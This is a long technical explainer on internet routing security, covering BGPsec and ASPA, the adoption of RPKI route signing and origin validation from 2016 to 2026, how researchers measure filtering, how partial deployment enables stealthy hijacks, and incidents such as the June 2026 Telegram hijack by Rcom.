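Lychev and colleagues had analysed this problem in 2013, before BGPsec was finished. They modelled how a network normally chooses between routes to the same block:

1. It takes a route through a customer over one through a peer, and a peer over a provider, because customers pay and providers charge.
2. Among routes that are equal on cost, it takes the one with the shortest path.
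3. If there is still a tie, it uses technical details such as the location of the connection.

A network can rank a preference for signed routes before cost, between cost and path length, or after path length. An earlier survey of 100 operators asked which they would choose, and 29 gave no answer. Lychev and colleagues calculated how many more networks would avoid the attacker than with origin validation alone. The upper limit in the table holds no matter which networks adopt path validation. The last column comes from a simulation in which about half of all networks, including the largest providers, adopted path validation and the attacker targeted one of 17 big content companies.

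| Where a signed route gets preference | Operators who chose it | Ceiling on the gain | Gain for content companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before cost | 10% | about 40 points | at least 26 points |
| After cost, before path length | 20% | 29 points | 9.4 points |
| After path length | 41% | 15 points | 4 points |

The most popular policy brings the least security because of protocol downgrade attacks, in which a network abandons a signed route for a false, unsigned one. Lychev and colleagues give the example of a web-hosting company, AS 21740, with a signed route straight to its provider, the large carrier Level 3. An attacker falsely announces that it is directly connected to Level 3, and this false route reaches AS 21740 through a peer and is four steps long. AS 21740 switches to it because a peer costs less than a provider, even though the signed route is shorter. If AS 21740 ranked security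 before cost, it would keep the signed route. Lychev and colleagues proved that any network that ranks security first is protected from these attacks in this way, provided that the attacker was not already on its normal route.

The largest carriers gained least from path validation unless networks put security first when choosing routes. Most networks reach these carriers through a provider, the least preferred kind of route, so they usually choose a false route through a peer or customer instead. When all 13 top carriers and the edge networks connected to them adopted path validation, about a fifth of all networks had it. These adopters gained less than 0.2 points on average under either of the two weaker policies. Putting security first can also harm a network that has not adopted path validation. If its neighbour switches to a longer signed route, the network may choose the attacker's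 shorter one. More often, a neighbour's signed route protects such a network.

These results come from a model. The survey asked operators how they would use a protocol they were not yet running, and the 2012 map lacked many links between peers. Lychev and colleagues added more than 550,000 such links and found the same trends. No deployment has tested their predictions, because BGPsec is still almost unused nine years after it became a standard.

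BGPsec can only confirm good paths, because a forged path without signatures looks the same as an honest path through a network that has not adopted BGPsec. A ROA is more useful in partial deployment because a router can drop a false route that contradicts it, even though the attacker has signed nothing. An unsigned copy of an AI model presents the same problem as an unsigned path, since it is suspicious only if the deployer knows that the developer signs everything it publishes.

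### ASPA: a signed list of providers

Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA) works more like a ROA. A network signs a list of its providers and publishes it through RPKI. Validators fetch the lists as they do ROAs, and BGP messages do not change. Suppose AS 64500 lists only AS 64502, and AS 64666 sends its own provider the path "64666 64500". The route came from a customer, so every step up to that point should run from a customer to its provider. AS 64666 is not on AS 64500's list, so the route is invalid. The same check catches the leaked path "64501 64502 64500" if AS 64502 has signed a list, because AS 64501 is not one of its providers. The check is weaker when a network receives a route from its own provider, since that route may legitimately have gone up to a provider and back down to a customer.

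An attacker can get around a single signed provider list. AS 64666 can announce "64666 64502 64500", where AS 64502 is a real provider of AS 64500. If AS 64502 has not signed a list of its own, no record contradicts this path. The extra hop makes the forged route less attractive than the real one when they compete for the same prefix, but this doesn't matter if no one else announces the /24. Holders who publish an ASPA record therefore still need tight ROAs.

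ASPA is growing quickly from a low base. In a review of RPKI in 2025, APNIC (2026) reported that the number of networks with a record rose from 87 to 556 during the year, and put the share of networks in the routing system at about 0.5 per cent. The registries were only then opening the service to their members: RIPE NCC in 2025, ARIN by January 2026 and APNIC later in 2026. Ipregistry, citing the network company Hurricane Electric, gives 2,229 of 87,892 networks (2.5 per cent) on 26 July and 2,543 (2.9 per cent) on 2 September. Fewer networks check the records when they receive routes than publish them. Neither Hetzner nor any other network on the forged path of August 2026 had published one.

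## Why networks adopted route origin validation slowly and unevenly

ROAs were once almost as rare as ASPA records are now. In July 2016, Gilad and colleagues found ROAs for only 6.5 per cent of the prefixes in the routing table. Today about two thirds have one. Checking routes against ROAs has spread much less, and mainly among the largest carriers.

### Signed prefixes from 2016 to 2026

Signing is easy to measure because ROAs are public. *Demystifying RPKI-Invalid Prefixes* (Li, Wan and Chung, 2026) compares ROAs with recordings of the routing table from January 2023 to July 2024. APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026) gives figures for February 2026, and Ipregistry quotes a later count by Hurricane Electric.

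| Date | Prefixes with a ROA | Source |
|---|---|---|
| July 2016 | 6.5% | Gilad and colleagues |
| 2019 | under 20% | Li and colleagues |
| January 2023 | 43.6% | Li and colleagues |
| July 2024 | 52.8% | Li and colleagues |
| February 2026 | 62.3% (IPv4) | APNIC |
| 29 June 2026 | 67.4% | Ipregistry |

Hurricane Electric's total of 1,580,470 routes is about 50% larger than the IPv4 table, so the last row is only roughly comparable with the others.

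ROA coverage grew steadily until 2026. Madory (2024) reported in *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* that coverage passed half of all IPv4 routes in May 2024, after growing at nearly the same rate for four years. According to *RPKI's 2025 Year in Review* (2026), the number of addresses covered by ROAs grew by 10 per cent in 2025, about as much as the year before.

Large companies signed early, so the share of traffic going to routes with ROAs was higher than the share of routes that had them. In 2022 about a third of routes had ROAs, but just over half of the traffic in Kentik's records went to them. By May 2024 that share of traffic was 70.3 per cent. Madory attributes the high traffic share to big content companies and the networks that connect households.

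Adoption varies far more between regions than these averages show. In February 2026, 92.4 per cent of IPv4 routes in South East Asia were valid, compared with only 31.0 per cent in East Asia. Within East Asia, address holders in Taiwan and Mongolia had signed for nearly all their routes, while those in China and South Korea had signed for very few.

China then caught up within a few months. Its national registry, CNNIC, published ROAs for the country's main Internet providers, and the share of Chinese routes with a ROA rose from 4 per cent in April 2026 to 81 per cent in July, according to Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs*. This raised coverage in the Asia-Pacific region from 55 to 77 per cent. The number of triples that CNNIC's records produced for routers rose from 2,336 on 1 April to 95,535 on 20 July, and more than a fifth of the new ones were for China Mobile's backbone network alone.

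One ROA, apparently for that backbone, grew from 69 triples to 19,975. Bundling so many prefixes is risky because validators would discard all 19,975 triples if a single prefix fell outside the certificate.

### How researchers find out who checks

Router filters are not public, so outsiders have to infer them from the routes and packets that get through. Gilad and colleagues looked for large providers that passed on one of a network's routes but not another that contradicted a ROA. Of the 100 largest providers in 2016, 9 enforced origin validation, at least 78 did not, and the method could not classify the other 13.

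The largest carriers have changed most since then. Transit-free carriers reach the whole Internet without paying anyone to carry their traffic. By Madory's count, all but two of them rejected invalid routes in 2022, and all but one did after Zayo, a US carrier, extended its filters in April 2024. But *Beyond the Next Hop* (2026), a study of IPv6, found that several top carriers still carry some invalid routes. Both findings can be right, since a carrier may reject invalid routes from its peers and still accept them from customers.

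In 2023, Li, Lin and colleagues introduced RoVista, a method they used to test whether machines in more than 28,000 networks could reach live servers in prefixes that happened to be invalid. About 64 per cent of the networks had some protection, but only 12.3 per cent had full protection.

When a network cannot reach an invalid prefix, RoVista's test does not show whether the network or its provider dropped the route. The method also depends on invalid prefixes that are still visible, and the number of usable ones fell from 40 or 50 to about five as more carriers filtered them.

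Li, Xu and colleagues, in *RScope*, get round both problems by making a route invalid for only one validator at a time:

1. They announce a prefix of their own from their own network.
2. They run the repository that holds the ROA for this prefix, so every validator has to fetch the ROA from them.
3. They prepare two ROAs. The control ROA names their own network and makes the route valid. The test ROA names a different network and makes the same route invalid.
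4. They give the test ROA to one validator and the control ROA to all the others.
5. They send test packets from the prefix to addresses across the Internet and see which networks stop answering. A network that has dropped the route has no way to send a reply.

If a network stopped answering after the change, its routers probably get their data from the chosen validator. Most providers along the path still see a valid route, so their filters do not interfere.

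If a provider uses the chosen validator, it will drop the route, and its customers will stop answering even if they check nothing themselves. Timing helps to distinguish these customers from networks that filter independently. Each router fetches updates from its validator on its own schedule, every ten minutes by default, so independent networks lose contact at different moments, while customers of a filtering provider lose it together. In one test, 94 networks behind the US cable company Comcast went silent simultaneously, whereas networks using Cloudflare's public validator did so at varying times. Li and colleagues repeat the tests because two independent networks may go silent together once by chance.

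One study measured 21,827 networks, a little over a quarter of the Internet's total. Route origin validation protected 2,942 of them, of which 1,127 filtered invalid routes themselves. The other 1,800 or so relied on filtering by an upstream network, as most protected small networks do.

| Measurement | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RoVista, 2023 (Li and colleagues) | networks with some protection | 63.8% |
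| RoVista, 2023 (Li and colleagues) | networks with full protection | 12.3% |
| APNIC, February 2026 | measurement points behind a filter | 26.6% |
| *Beyond the Next Hop*, 2026 | networks almost fully protected, IPv6 | about 27% |
| RScope, since May 2025 (Li and colleagues) | networks protected by anyone's filter | 13.5% |
| RScope, since May 2025 (Li and colleagues) | networks that filter for themselves | 5.2% |

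The rows count different things in different samples, so they do not form a trend. On every measure except the first, checking is far behind signing. Many of the networks that do check also have little redundancy in their checking. Of those that filter for themselves, 52 per cent rely on a single validator, although Bush advises using several.

### Little reward for going first

Gilad and colleagues described a circular dependency in which networks gain little from checking routes while most prefixes have no ROA, and address holders gain little from signing ROAs while few networks check. They pointed out that DNSSEC, which signs domain name records, has the same problem. Small networks also had a reason to leave the checking to others, because in simulations their safety depended almost entirely on whether the largest providers checked.

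The circular dependence between signing and checking explains 2016 better than the years since. Holders kept signing while most networks still did not check. They needed only the few carriers through which most routes pass to filter, and nearly all of those did by 2022. If signers had mainly been waiting for the carriers, coverage should have grown faster around then, but Madory's curve shows no such change. Most networks still do not filter, although the shortage of signed prefixes stopped being a good reason not to once most prefixes had ROAs.

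### Mistakes that look like hijacks

In the survey by Gilad and colleagues, the most common reason for not checking routes was the fear of losing contact with legitimate networks. More than 30 per cent of respondents gave this reason, more than cited a lack of customer demand or too little benefit. The fear had some basis, because over 8 per cent of the prefixes with ROAs were invalid in 2016, mostly through errors, and a network that dropped them would have lost routes to hundreds of organisations. Some of those addresses would have stayed reachable, however, because 38 per cent of the invalid routes lay inside a larger block that the network announcing them also announced validly, and traffic would have followed that route instead.

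The records have improved a great deal. In July 2024, 6,802 prefixes were invalid, about 1 per cent of those with ROAs, compared with 8 per cent in 2016. But the number is falling slowly, from 7,989 in January 2023. Over those 18 months, Li, Wan and Chung found 42,654 different prefixes that were invalid at some point, for an average of roughly three months each. They attributed 96.9 per cent of them to misconfiguration.

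Earlier methods had explained 83.1 per cent of the same prefixes, through errors such as a wrong maximum length or a ROA that names another network of the same company. Two business arrangements account for most of the remainder:

- In address leasing, the owner of a block rents it to another company but keeps control of the ROA. The tenant has to ask the owner, often by email and through a broker, to add its network to the ROA. If the owner forgets, the tenant's routes are invalid.
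- In what Li and colleagues call opaque transit, a company asks a provider to announce its addresses, for example so that the provider can filter out attack traffic, and the provider passes the clean traffic back through a tunnel. The company's own number never appears on the path, so if its ROA does not list the provider, the route looks just like a hijack.

Li and colleagues interviewed eight large Internet providers and eight leasing brokers. At three of the providers, the routing team announced prefixes before the team in charge of addresses had updated the ROAs. Five of the brokers had no automatic monitoring. Mistakes that involved a broker took two to five times as long to fix as internal ones.

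The 96.9 per cent figure is partly inferred. Li and colleagues contacted 174 operators whose prefixes had set off hijack alarms, and all confirmed a configuration error, but for most of the other prefixes the attribution rests on patterns in routing and registration data. *Right the Ship* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also found that many invalid routes were legitimate or harmless.

Nearly all the invalid prefixes that a filtering network drops on an ordinary day belong to honest operators. A one-day count makes the check look worse than it is, because a misconfigured prefix can stay in the table for months, while a hijack is often over in hours. Dropping an invalid route also rarely cuts anyone off. Li's *Demystifying RPKI-Invalid Prefixes* reports tests of more than 4,000 invalid prefixes from over 1,600 networks. Of these prefixes, 3.1 per cent were unreachable from at least one place,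 and another 18.5 per cent were reachable by a different route than intended, which sometimes bypassed the service meant to filter out attacks.

Mistakes can still have serious consequences for those who make them. North Korea has only four /24 blocks in the routing table, and it disconnected the whole country by misconfiguring a ROA for them. In January 2024 an intruder logged into the registry account of Orange España with the leaked password "ripeadmin" and changed its authorisations so that many of its routes became invalid. One of these routes disappeared from more than 80 per cent of the networks that Madory monitors. Li, Xu and Chung, in *RScope (or RoVista+)*, found that a changed ROA takes 60 to 120 minutes to take effect in routers, which also delays repairs.

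### Waiting for another organisation to sign

An organisation that gets its addresses from a provider cannot sign ROAs for them until the provider has a certificate. In 2016 the carrier Level 3 had no certificate for 8.0.0.0/8, its block of more than 16 million addresses, so more than 500 organisations with addresses from that block, including Twitter, LinkedIn and eBay, could not sign ROAs.

A provider's ROA can also invalidate its customers' routes. In France, Orange signed a ROA for 194.2.0.0/15 under its own AS number before customers such as the food company Danone and the games company Ubisoft had signed for their blocks.

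These dependencies explain some important cases but not the general delay. According to Gilad and colleagues, about 20 per cent of prefixes needed another organisation to obtain a certificate first, and these made up less than 10 per cent of the address space. About 90 per cent of the unsigned prefixes contained no customers' routes that a ROA could break. But the other 10 per cent covered a large part of the address space and belonged to some of the world's largest providers, so a few companies with a real obstacle left many addresses unsigned.

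Address leasing has since created a new version of the same problem, because the tenant can neither sign for itself nor force the owner to sign. The RScope team met a similar limit when looking for IPv4 addresses for its tests. The team needed delegated RPKI to run its own repository, but brokers and its university's IT department could offer only hosted RPKI.

### Why signing is the easier half

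Neither signing nor checking costs much in equipment, and Gilad and colleagues called checking a modest, one-time installation. A holder who signs protects its own addresses and can correct its own record if it makes a mistake. An operator who checks, however, mostly protects other people's addresses, and its customers may lose access to a website because of an error at a company the operator has never dealt with.

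APNIC gives a similar explanation for the gap in 2026. Operators sign first because the risk is low and the tools are good. They put off checking because they worry about dropping traffic, have old systems for setting up customers, and do not know whether their customers' records are right. In Indonesia, for example, IPv4 coverage rose from just over 60 per cent to 90.6 per cent during 2025, while measured checking reached only just over 22 per cent.

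North America also had a legal obstacle. To use ARIN's trust anchor, a network must accept a long agreement that protects the registry against lawsuits over its data, and some providers refuse. Madory compared two deliberately invalid test routes, one with its ROA under ARIN and the other under RIPE NCC. Their spread differed slightly, and he thinks slightly fewer networks reject routes based on ARIN's records. Two test routes are not much evidence, however.

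### What got networks to sign and check

Checking spread mainly through the decisions of a few large carriers. Between January 2022 and April 2024, the number of monitoring points at which Madory found the average invalid route fell by 24 per cent, from 82.5 to 62.5. APNIC notes that a country's measured rate of validation can rise quickly once a few of its main carriers switch on their filters. Zayo limited the risk by introducing its filters in stages. In 2022 it began to reject invalid routes from its peers, which changed little because nearly all its large peers were already filtering. It began rejecting them from its paying customers only in April 2024, one part of its network at a time. APNIC recommends a similar sequence, in which an operator first monitors invalid routes without blocking them, then blocks some, then all.

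Registries have mattered more for signing. Hosted RPKI lets address holders sign without running their own software, and a national registry that takes the initiative can cover most of a country in one campaign, as CNNIC did. Small economies have an advantage because they have few prefixes to sign for. The Dutch test site Internet.nl added an RPKI check that showed anyone whether a website's addresses were signed. SIDN's *Adoption of RPKI/ROV security protocol progressing very quickly* reports that RPKI covered 88 per cent of web servers under the .nl domain in February 2025, but it does not establish how much the test contributed.

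The evidence for voluntary norms is mixed. The main programme is MANRS (Mutually Agreed Norms for Routing Security), whose members commit to practices such as filtering false routes and keeping their records correct. Membership may have improved China Telecom's filters, but it did not get the company's addresses signed. China Telecom joined in late 2020 after several large route leaks, and Kentik finds no major leak by a Chinese telecoms company since. But in April 2026, CNNIC's records still had only four triples for the company's network AS 4134. By July there were 2,768.

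Governments have mostly relied on guidance. In 2024 the Biden administration published a Roadmap to Enhance Internet Routing Security, which drew on work by Taejoong Chung, who helped develop RoVista, according to Virginia Tech's *Securing internet routing becomes federal priority* (2024). Earlier that year, in June, the US telecoms regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), proposed binding rules. Every broadband provider would have to write a plan for securing its routing with RPKI, and nine of the largest would also report data every quarter. Large providers that reached a set level of security could stop filing detailed plans, and smaller ones would show the FCC theirs only on request.

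The proposal appears never to have become a final rule, and US policy has since moved towards voluntary cooperation. In late 2025 the FCC withdrew a broader ruling from that January on telecoms carriers' cybersecurity, preferring to work with the companies. The withdrawal was not about BGP. On 29 July 2026 the GAO (2026), the audit office of the US Congress, issued a decision on whether the FCC should have submitted the withdrawal to Congress as a rule.

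Validation is most common in North America. In February 2026 APNIC measured 61.3 per cent in ARIN's area, compared with 35.3 per cent in RIPE NCC's and 13.2 per cent in its own. ARIN's area reached that level despite the legal agreement and without a binding federal rule on routing, probably because a few carriers there serve most users. A rule might still have led more of the smaller providers to filter, since they have less to gain from doing so on their own.

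## What partial deployment did to the protection

A provider that does not filter invalid routes also puts other networks at risk, including networks that do filter. Gilad and colleagues showed this with a four-network example. AS 1 holds 1.1.0.0/16, has signed a ROA for it and announces it. AS 2 is a provider that connects AS 1, an attacker (AS 666) and a customer, AS 3, which sends all its traffic through AS 2. Where that traffic goes depends on which networks filter and on whether the attacker announces the whole /16 or just 1.1.1.0/24 inside it.

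| Who drops invalid routes | The attacker announces | Result for AS 3 |
|---|---|---|
| only AS 2 | 1.1.1.0/24 | its traffic reaches AS 1 |
| only AS 3 | 1.1.0.0/16 | it may lose contact with AS 1 |
| only AS 3 | 1.1.1.0/24 | its traffic for the /24 goes to the attacker |

If AS 2 filters, it drops the false /24, so AS 3 never receives it and is safe even though it has installed nothing. Gilad and colleagues call this a collateral benefit.

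If only AS 3 filters and the attacker announces the /16, AS 2 has two routes to the same block and passes on only the one it uses. If that is the attacker's route, AS 3 drops it and has no route to AS 1. Without the filter, AS 3 would have sent its traffic to the attacker, so the filter turns a hijack into an outage. That is usually an improvement when the rejected route is an attack, but the filter only does harm when the route comes from a legitimate network that somebody forgot to put in the ROA.

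If the attacker announces the /24 instead, AS 2 treats the /16 and the /24 as separate destinations and passes on a route for each. AS 3 drops the false /24 and keeps the genuine /16. A packet for 1.1.1.5 therefore leaves AS 3 on the /16 route, towards AS 2. But AS 2 looks up the address in its own table, finds the attacker's /24 and sends the packet to AS 666. The operator of AS 3 sees only a correct path to AS 1. APNIC's *Where did my packet go?* (2022) also warned operators that traffic from a network that filters can still end up at an invalid origin.

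Gilad and colleagues call both the outage and the diversion collateral damage, and both happen because AS 2 does not filter. AS 3 would have lost the diverted packets even without its own filter, so filtering did not make its traffic less safe.

### Simulated hijacks on the Internet of 2016

Gilad and colleagues then simulated hijacks on a map of the Internet's connections from July 2016, using a million random pairs of attacker and address holder. All the attacked prefixes had ROAs. The simulations varied which of the largest providers, ranked by number of customer networks, dropped invalid routes.

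| Large providers that filter | Success of hijacks of the same block | Success of subprefix hijacks |
|---|---|---|
| all of the top 100 | under 5% | about 22% |
| a random quarter of the top 400 | about 40% | about 90% |

About 100 providers filter in both rows, but in the lower row they are mixed with 300 large providers that do not. A false route needs only one path around the filters, and it nearly always has one when three in four large providers pass it on. Subprefix hijacks benefit most because no legitimate route competes with the false /24.

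Protection on the real Internet of 2016 was much worse than in either row, because hardly any of the largest providers filtered. Even if all the other networks, tens of thousands of them, had filtered, subprefix hijacks would still have succeeded about 60 per cent of the time.

The simulations assume that a network filters either completely or not at all, so they leave out the exceptions that many carriers make for their customers. Hlavacek, Shulman and colleagues (2023), in *Keep Your Friends Close, but Your Routeservers Closer*, objected that such simulations assume some share of networks filter, instead of using the networks that actually do. They announced their own prefixes in valid and invalid form and traced the paths that traffic took to them. They found filtering at about 27 per cent of the roughly 2,400 networks they measured, and extensive evidence of it at 9 of the 15 transit-free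 carriers.

To find out which filters matter, the study combined the traced paths into a map of 2,156 networks joined by 3,810 links. Removing the links to filtering networks left 1,974 links, and the largest group of networks that a false route could still travel through had 1,315 members. The map leaves out the business rules that limit where routes go, so it is a poor guide to how far any single hijack would spread, but it is better for comparing kinds of filters.

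Hlavacek and colleagues studied Internet exchanges, where many networks connect. An exchange usually runs a route server, a central machine that lets members swap routes without connecting to each other separately, and large exchanges filter out invalid routes there. Removing only the links that seemed to run through filtering route servers left 2,110 of the 2,156 networks connected. Many members bypass the route server and connect directly, and at the five exchanges studied most closely, the average direct connection carried 3.4 times as many paths. Between 27 and 40 per cent of the paths observed at these exchanges were invalid, although all five route servers dropped invalid routes.

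### Hijacks that filtering hides

The diversion at AS 2 is an example of what Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Stealthy BGP Hijacking Risk in the ROV Era*, call stealthy hijacking. It involves a victim whose traffic goes astray, a target that holds the addresses, and a hijacker. A hijack is stealthy if it meets these conditions:

- The hijacker announces the target's block or a smaller block inside it.
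- The victim has a route to the target but none to the hijacker.
- Some other network on the victim's path to the target has accepted the hijacker's route.

A victim that does not filter is in the same position as AS 3 if its provider drops the false route but sends traffic through a third network that accepted it.

Chen and colleagues looked for real cases in public routing tables from January and February 2025, using a daily snapshot of about 50 million routes from more than 370 networks. They searched for pairs of routes with different origins, one valid and one invalid under ROAs, where the invalid route led to the same address block as the valid one or to a smaller block inside it. The network with the valid route also had to have no route to the invalid origin, and the two paths had to share at least one network, where traffic could change direction. They kept only cases in which the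 invalid origin also conflicted with two other kinds of registry record.

The search produced 1,394 sightings but only 110 distinct incidents, because many incidents turned up day after day. Of the 110, 67 showed signs of ordinary traffic engineering or careless configuration and 43 did not. Subprefixes were involved in 91 of the 110. Chen and colleagues also published 318 high-confidence incidents, for which they could see the false route in the diverting network's own routing table. The 318 are probably repeated sightings too, because only 22 of the 110 distinct incidents met that condition. The search must also have missed some incidents, because more than 40 per cent of those it found were visible from just one of the contributing networks.

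In one case, which lasted the full two months, the Singapore provider SingNet announced 203.127.0.0/16 and Innove Communications announced 203.127.225.0/24 without authorisation. The carrier SEACOM filters invalid routes, and its table contained only SingNet's /16. But SEACOM's route to SingNet ran through Telecom Italia Sparkle, which had accepted the /24. When Chen and colleagues ran a trace from SEACOM's network on 10 February 2025, the packets reached Innove. They reported the case to Globe Telecom, which promised to investigate, but could not establish whether the announcement was deliberate.

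To estimate the overall risk, Chen and colleagues modeled 77,600 networks. They calculated every network's route to every other one twice, first across the whole Internet to find the genuine routes, then without the networks that filter to find where false routes could go. They then counted how often a random hijacker would capture a random victim's traffic to a random target.

| Type of hijack | If nobody filtered | With the filtering of March 2025 |
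|---|---|---|
| Subprefix, victim receives the false route | 98.6% | 41.9% |
| Subprefix, hidden from the victim | 0% | 14.1% |
| Same block, victim receives the false route | 35.4% | 10.6% |
| Same block, hidden from the victim | 0% | 0.2% |

Filtering cut the total success rate of subprefix hijacks from 98.6 to 56.0 per cent, but Chen and colleagues write that it also raised the risk of stealthy hijacking from zero to 14.1 per cent. About a quarter of the hijacks that still succeed are now hidden. Chen and colleagues add that every stealthy hijack would also have worked without filters, because removing a filter can only help a false route spread. They call the shift from visible to hidden hijacks a byproduct of partial deployment, not a flaw in origin validation.

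The concealment still makes hijacks harder to detect, because many detection systems look for suspicious routes in routing tables, and the victim's table has none. For the same reason, investigators later have trouble working out whose traffic was affected.

The model's accuracy depends on its list of filtering networks. Of the 7,275 networks on the list, 6,655 appear in RoVista's results, which include networks that have no filter of their own and are protected only by a provider's. The model may understate how far false routes spread, because such a network would accept a false route from one of its customers. When Chen and colleagues left RoVista's results out, however, the model recognised only 28 per cent of the 318 incidents, compared with 96 per cent with all the data. They had no collection of cases known to be harmless, so the model's false alarm rate is unknown.

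Stealthy hijacking should eventually become rarer as more networks filter. The modelled risk for both kinds of hijack together rose from 10.5 per cent in October 2023 to 14.5 per cent in March 2025. In simulations it fell to 10.1 per cent when another tenth of all networks filtered, and to nearly zero once more than 40 per cent did. Stealthy hijacks are uncommon when few networks filter, because victims usually see the false route, and when many do, because the route hardly spreads.

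Until then, a filtering network can use an extension called ROV++, which treats an invalid route as a warning about the networks on its path. With ROV++, AS 3 would look for a route to 1.1.1.0/24 that avoids AS 2 and, if it found none, discard the packets so that they didn't reach the attacker. ROV++ fails when another network has already filtered out the false route, because AS 3 would then get no warning.

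### Where packets went in 2026

Models can show which hijacks are possible, but finding out where traffic goes requires tests with real packets. *Beyond the Next Hop* reports 169.5 million traceroutes, which list the routers a packet passes through. The researchers ran them between 10 April and 6 July 2026 from 1,811 networks to 2,764 IPv6 prefixes for which somebody was announcing an invalid route. They left out prefixes where the same network also announced a larger block that was not invalid, because the traffic would have reached that network either way. Most of the traceroutes had gaps, so the researchers worked out the destination from the networks they could identify within two steps of it.

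The outcome depended mostly on whether routers had another route to choose. In the round of 30 June, a quarter of the traceroutes went to the invalid origin when the prefix had no other route, compared with fewer than a tenth when a valid or unsigned route also existed. The share of traceroutes that went to invalid origins fell from 17.9 per cent in the first seven rounds to 14.0 per cent in the last seven.

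One carrier's filters contributed to that decline. In late April, Angola Cables seems to have tightened its IPv6 filters. Before the change, traffic through the company went to an invalid origin for 45.4 per cent of a fixed group of prefixes. The next day the figure was 20.1 per cent, and after about a week it averaged 5.0 per cent.

Networks with good protection were not completely safe. Even where APNIC measured a filtering rate above 99 per cent, an average of 8.7 per cent of networks still sent traffic to the invalid origin of a prefix that had no other route. When the prefix had another route, between 0.5 and 3.1 per cent did.

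The study also found collateral damage at Telecom Italia Sparkle, the same carrier that diverted SEACOM's traffic. Telconet, a provider in Ecuador, announced an invalid /48 inside a /32 that its customer APROSVA announced validly. In public routing tables, 259 networks had the /32 and 55 had the /48. Yet for this prefix and two similar ones, between 53 and 65 per cent of the traceroutes went to the invalid origin. Another 27 to 38 per cent showed signs of both routes, and nearly all of these started on the valid one before a network along the way diverted them.

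Few of these invalid routes were likely to be attacks. In Telconet's case, a provider was announcing its customer's addresses. For 80 prefixes that had no other route, more than half of the measured networks sent traffic to the invalid origin. In 70 of these cases, the origin was the authorised network announcing too small a block, another network of the same organisation, or a direct provider or customer of the authorised network. Invalid routes with one of these explanations attracted traffic from 30.1 per cent of networks on average, compared with 9.7 per cent for unexplained ones. The researchers suspect that some operators deliberately accept these routes to keep the destinations reachable. If so, the traceroutes overstate how much traffic an unknown hijacker would get.

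### How far a false route spreads now

Measurements of how far invalid routes spread suggest that filtering works better than its low adoption among networks would imply. Madory and Snijders count how many of the networks that feed RouteViews, a public archive of routing tables, carry a given invalid route. In 2022 such a route could reach at most half of them. By 2026, according to Kentik, invalid routes rarely spread beyond a third of the Internet. The set of invalid routes measured changes from month to month, but test routes that RIPE NCC and Snijders deliberately keep invalid also became less visible between 2022 and 2024.

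A hijacker can capture traffic from more than a third of the Internet with a route that only a third of it accepts. For example, relatively few networks had the route for Telconet's /48 in their tables, but one of them was a large carrier that many others sent their traffic through. Counting the routing tables that contain a hijacked route misses every network that loses traffic to the hijacker without having the route itself.

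Government blocks that leak abroad are a good test of filtering because the same mistake has happened with and without signed routes. During the military coup in Myanmar in February 2021, an Internet provider in the country blocked Twitter by announcing its addresses, and the false routes leaked and disrupted the service in neighbouring countries. Twitter then signed ROAs for all its routes. When a Russian network made the same mistake a year later, after the invasion of Ukraine, the effect abroad was much smaller. *When Local Blocks Go Global* (Madory, 2026) adds that when a Brazilian provider leaked a block of the same service, by then called X, other networks filtered out the false routes almost completely.

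These cases are not a controlled experiment, because the networks that leaked the routes had different connections. Outsiders also can't always tell which filter stopped a route. After an Iraqi government network leaked the routes it used to block the messaging service Telegram, Madory (2023) credited Telegram's use of RPKI with limiting the disruption, in *Iraq Blocks Telegram, Leaks Blackhole BGP Routes*. In 2026 Madory still thought this likely but wrote that it was impossible to know for sure.

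### The Telegram hijack of June 2026

On 16 June 2026 the Indian government ordered Telegram blocked until 22 June because fraudsters were using it to sell what they said were leaked papers for a medical entrance exam. The Indian carrier Rcom (AS 18101) announced Telegram's addresses to discard the traffic, and the routes leaked abroad, as Pakistan Telecom's had in 2008.

- At 07:17 UTC Rcom began to announce several of Telegram's blocks, among them 91.108.4.0/22. A small part of Telegram's worldwide traffic went to India and disappeared.
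- Telegram responded by announcing smaller blocks, and its traffic recovered.
- At 16:14 UTC Rcom started to announce the smaller blocks too, and some of the traffic went astray again until the false routes disappeared.

Only 1.6 per cent of the networks that supply Kentik with routes had the false route for 91.108.4.0/22. Telegram had signed ROAs for all its routes, and Madory thinks this is probably why the figure was so low. The comparison with YouTube's case makes origin validation look slightly more effective than it was. Pakistan Telecom announced a smaller block than YouTube did, so at first no genuine route competed with the false one, whereas Rcom announced the same /22 as Telegram. Some networks would have kept Telegram's route even if nobody had filtered.

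The hijack still disrupted Telegram in numerous countries. Madory blames Rcom's transit provider FLAG, Tata Communications and Bharti Airtel for passing on the invalid routes. If they had filtered them, the incident would have stayed inside India. Bhatia (2026), in *Telegram prefixes hijack by Rcom AS18101*, also names FLAG and Tata. Bhatia found that about four hours after the second wave began, some of the false routes were visible only behind Tata and only in India, either because FLAG had filtered them or because Rcom had withdrawn them. Xynou and Filastò (2026), in *India blocked Telegram during exams*, also credit international carriers' filters with limiting the damage, but rely on Kentik for this. Their own tests measured access inside India, where some providers blocked Telegram with methods that cannot leak into BGP, such as false answers to requests for Telegram's address.

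The false routes were easy to catch because Rcom announced Telegram's addresses under its own AS number. Madory sees the announcement of the smaller blocks as clear evidence that Rcom meant to hijack the addresses, though only within India. Bhatia thinks somebody copied Telegram's prefixes into the wrong list, and points out that a deliberate attacker would have forged one of Telegram's AS numbers as the origin.

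Over the next few days, several other Indian networks also announced Telegram's addresses, mostly in IPv6. Bhatia (2026), in *Telegram BGP hijack due to weird blackholing config*, found one of these routes only in smaller Indian networks, none of which was likely to carry it abroad. The route did no harm elsewhere because of those networks' position in the Internet, whether or not anyone filtered it.

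### Whether partial deployment "undermined" the protection

It is fair to say that partial deployment undermined the protection of holders who signed early. In 2016 a company could sign a perfect ROA, and most of the largest providers would still have accepted a hijacker's route. But most of that protection was only delayed, because the same ROA became useful once the big carriers started to filter, with no further work by the holder. Twitter's ROAs proved useful within about a year, while many that other holders had signed before 2016 took much longer.

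Protection against subprefix hijacks is still delayed. In 2017, Gilad and colleagues predicted that these hijacks would succeed about 22 per cent of the time if the 100 largest providers filtered, while Chen and colleagues' model estimates 56 per cent for 2025. The two models differ in other ways, but the 100 largest providers also do not all filter yet. Nearly all the transit-free carriers do, but there are only about 15 of them.

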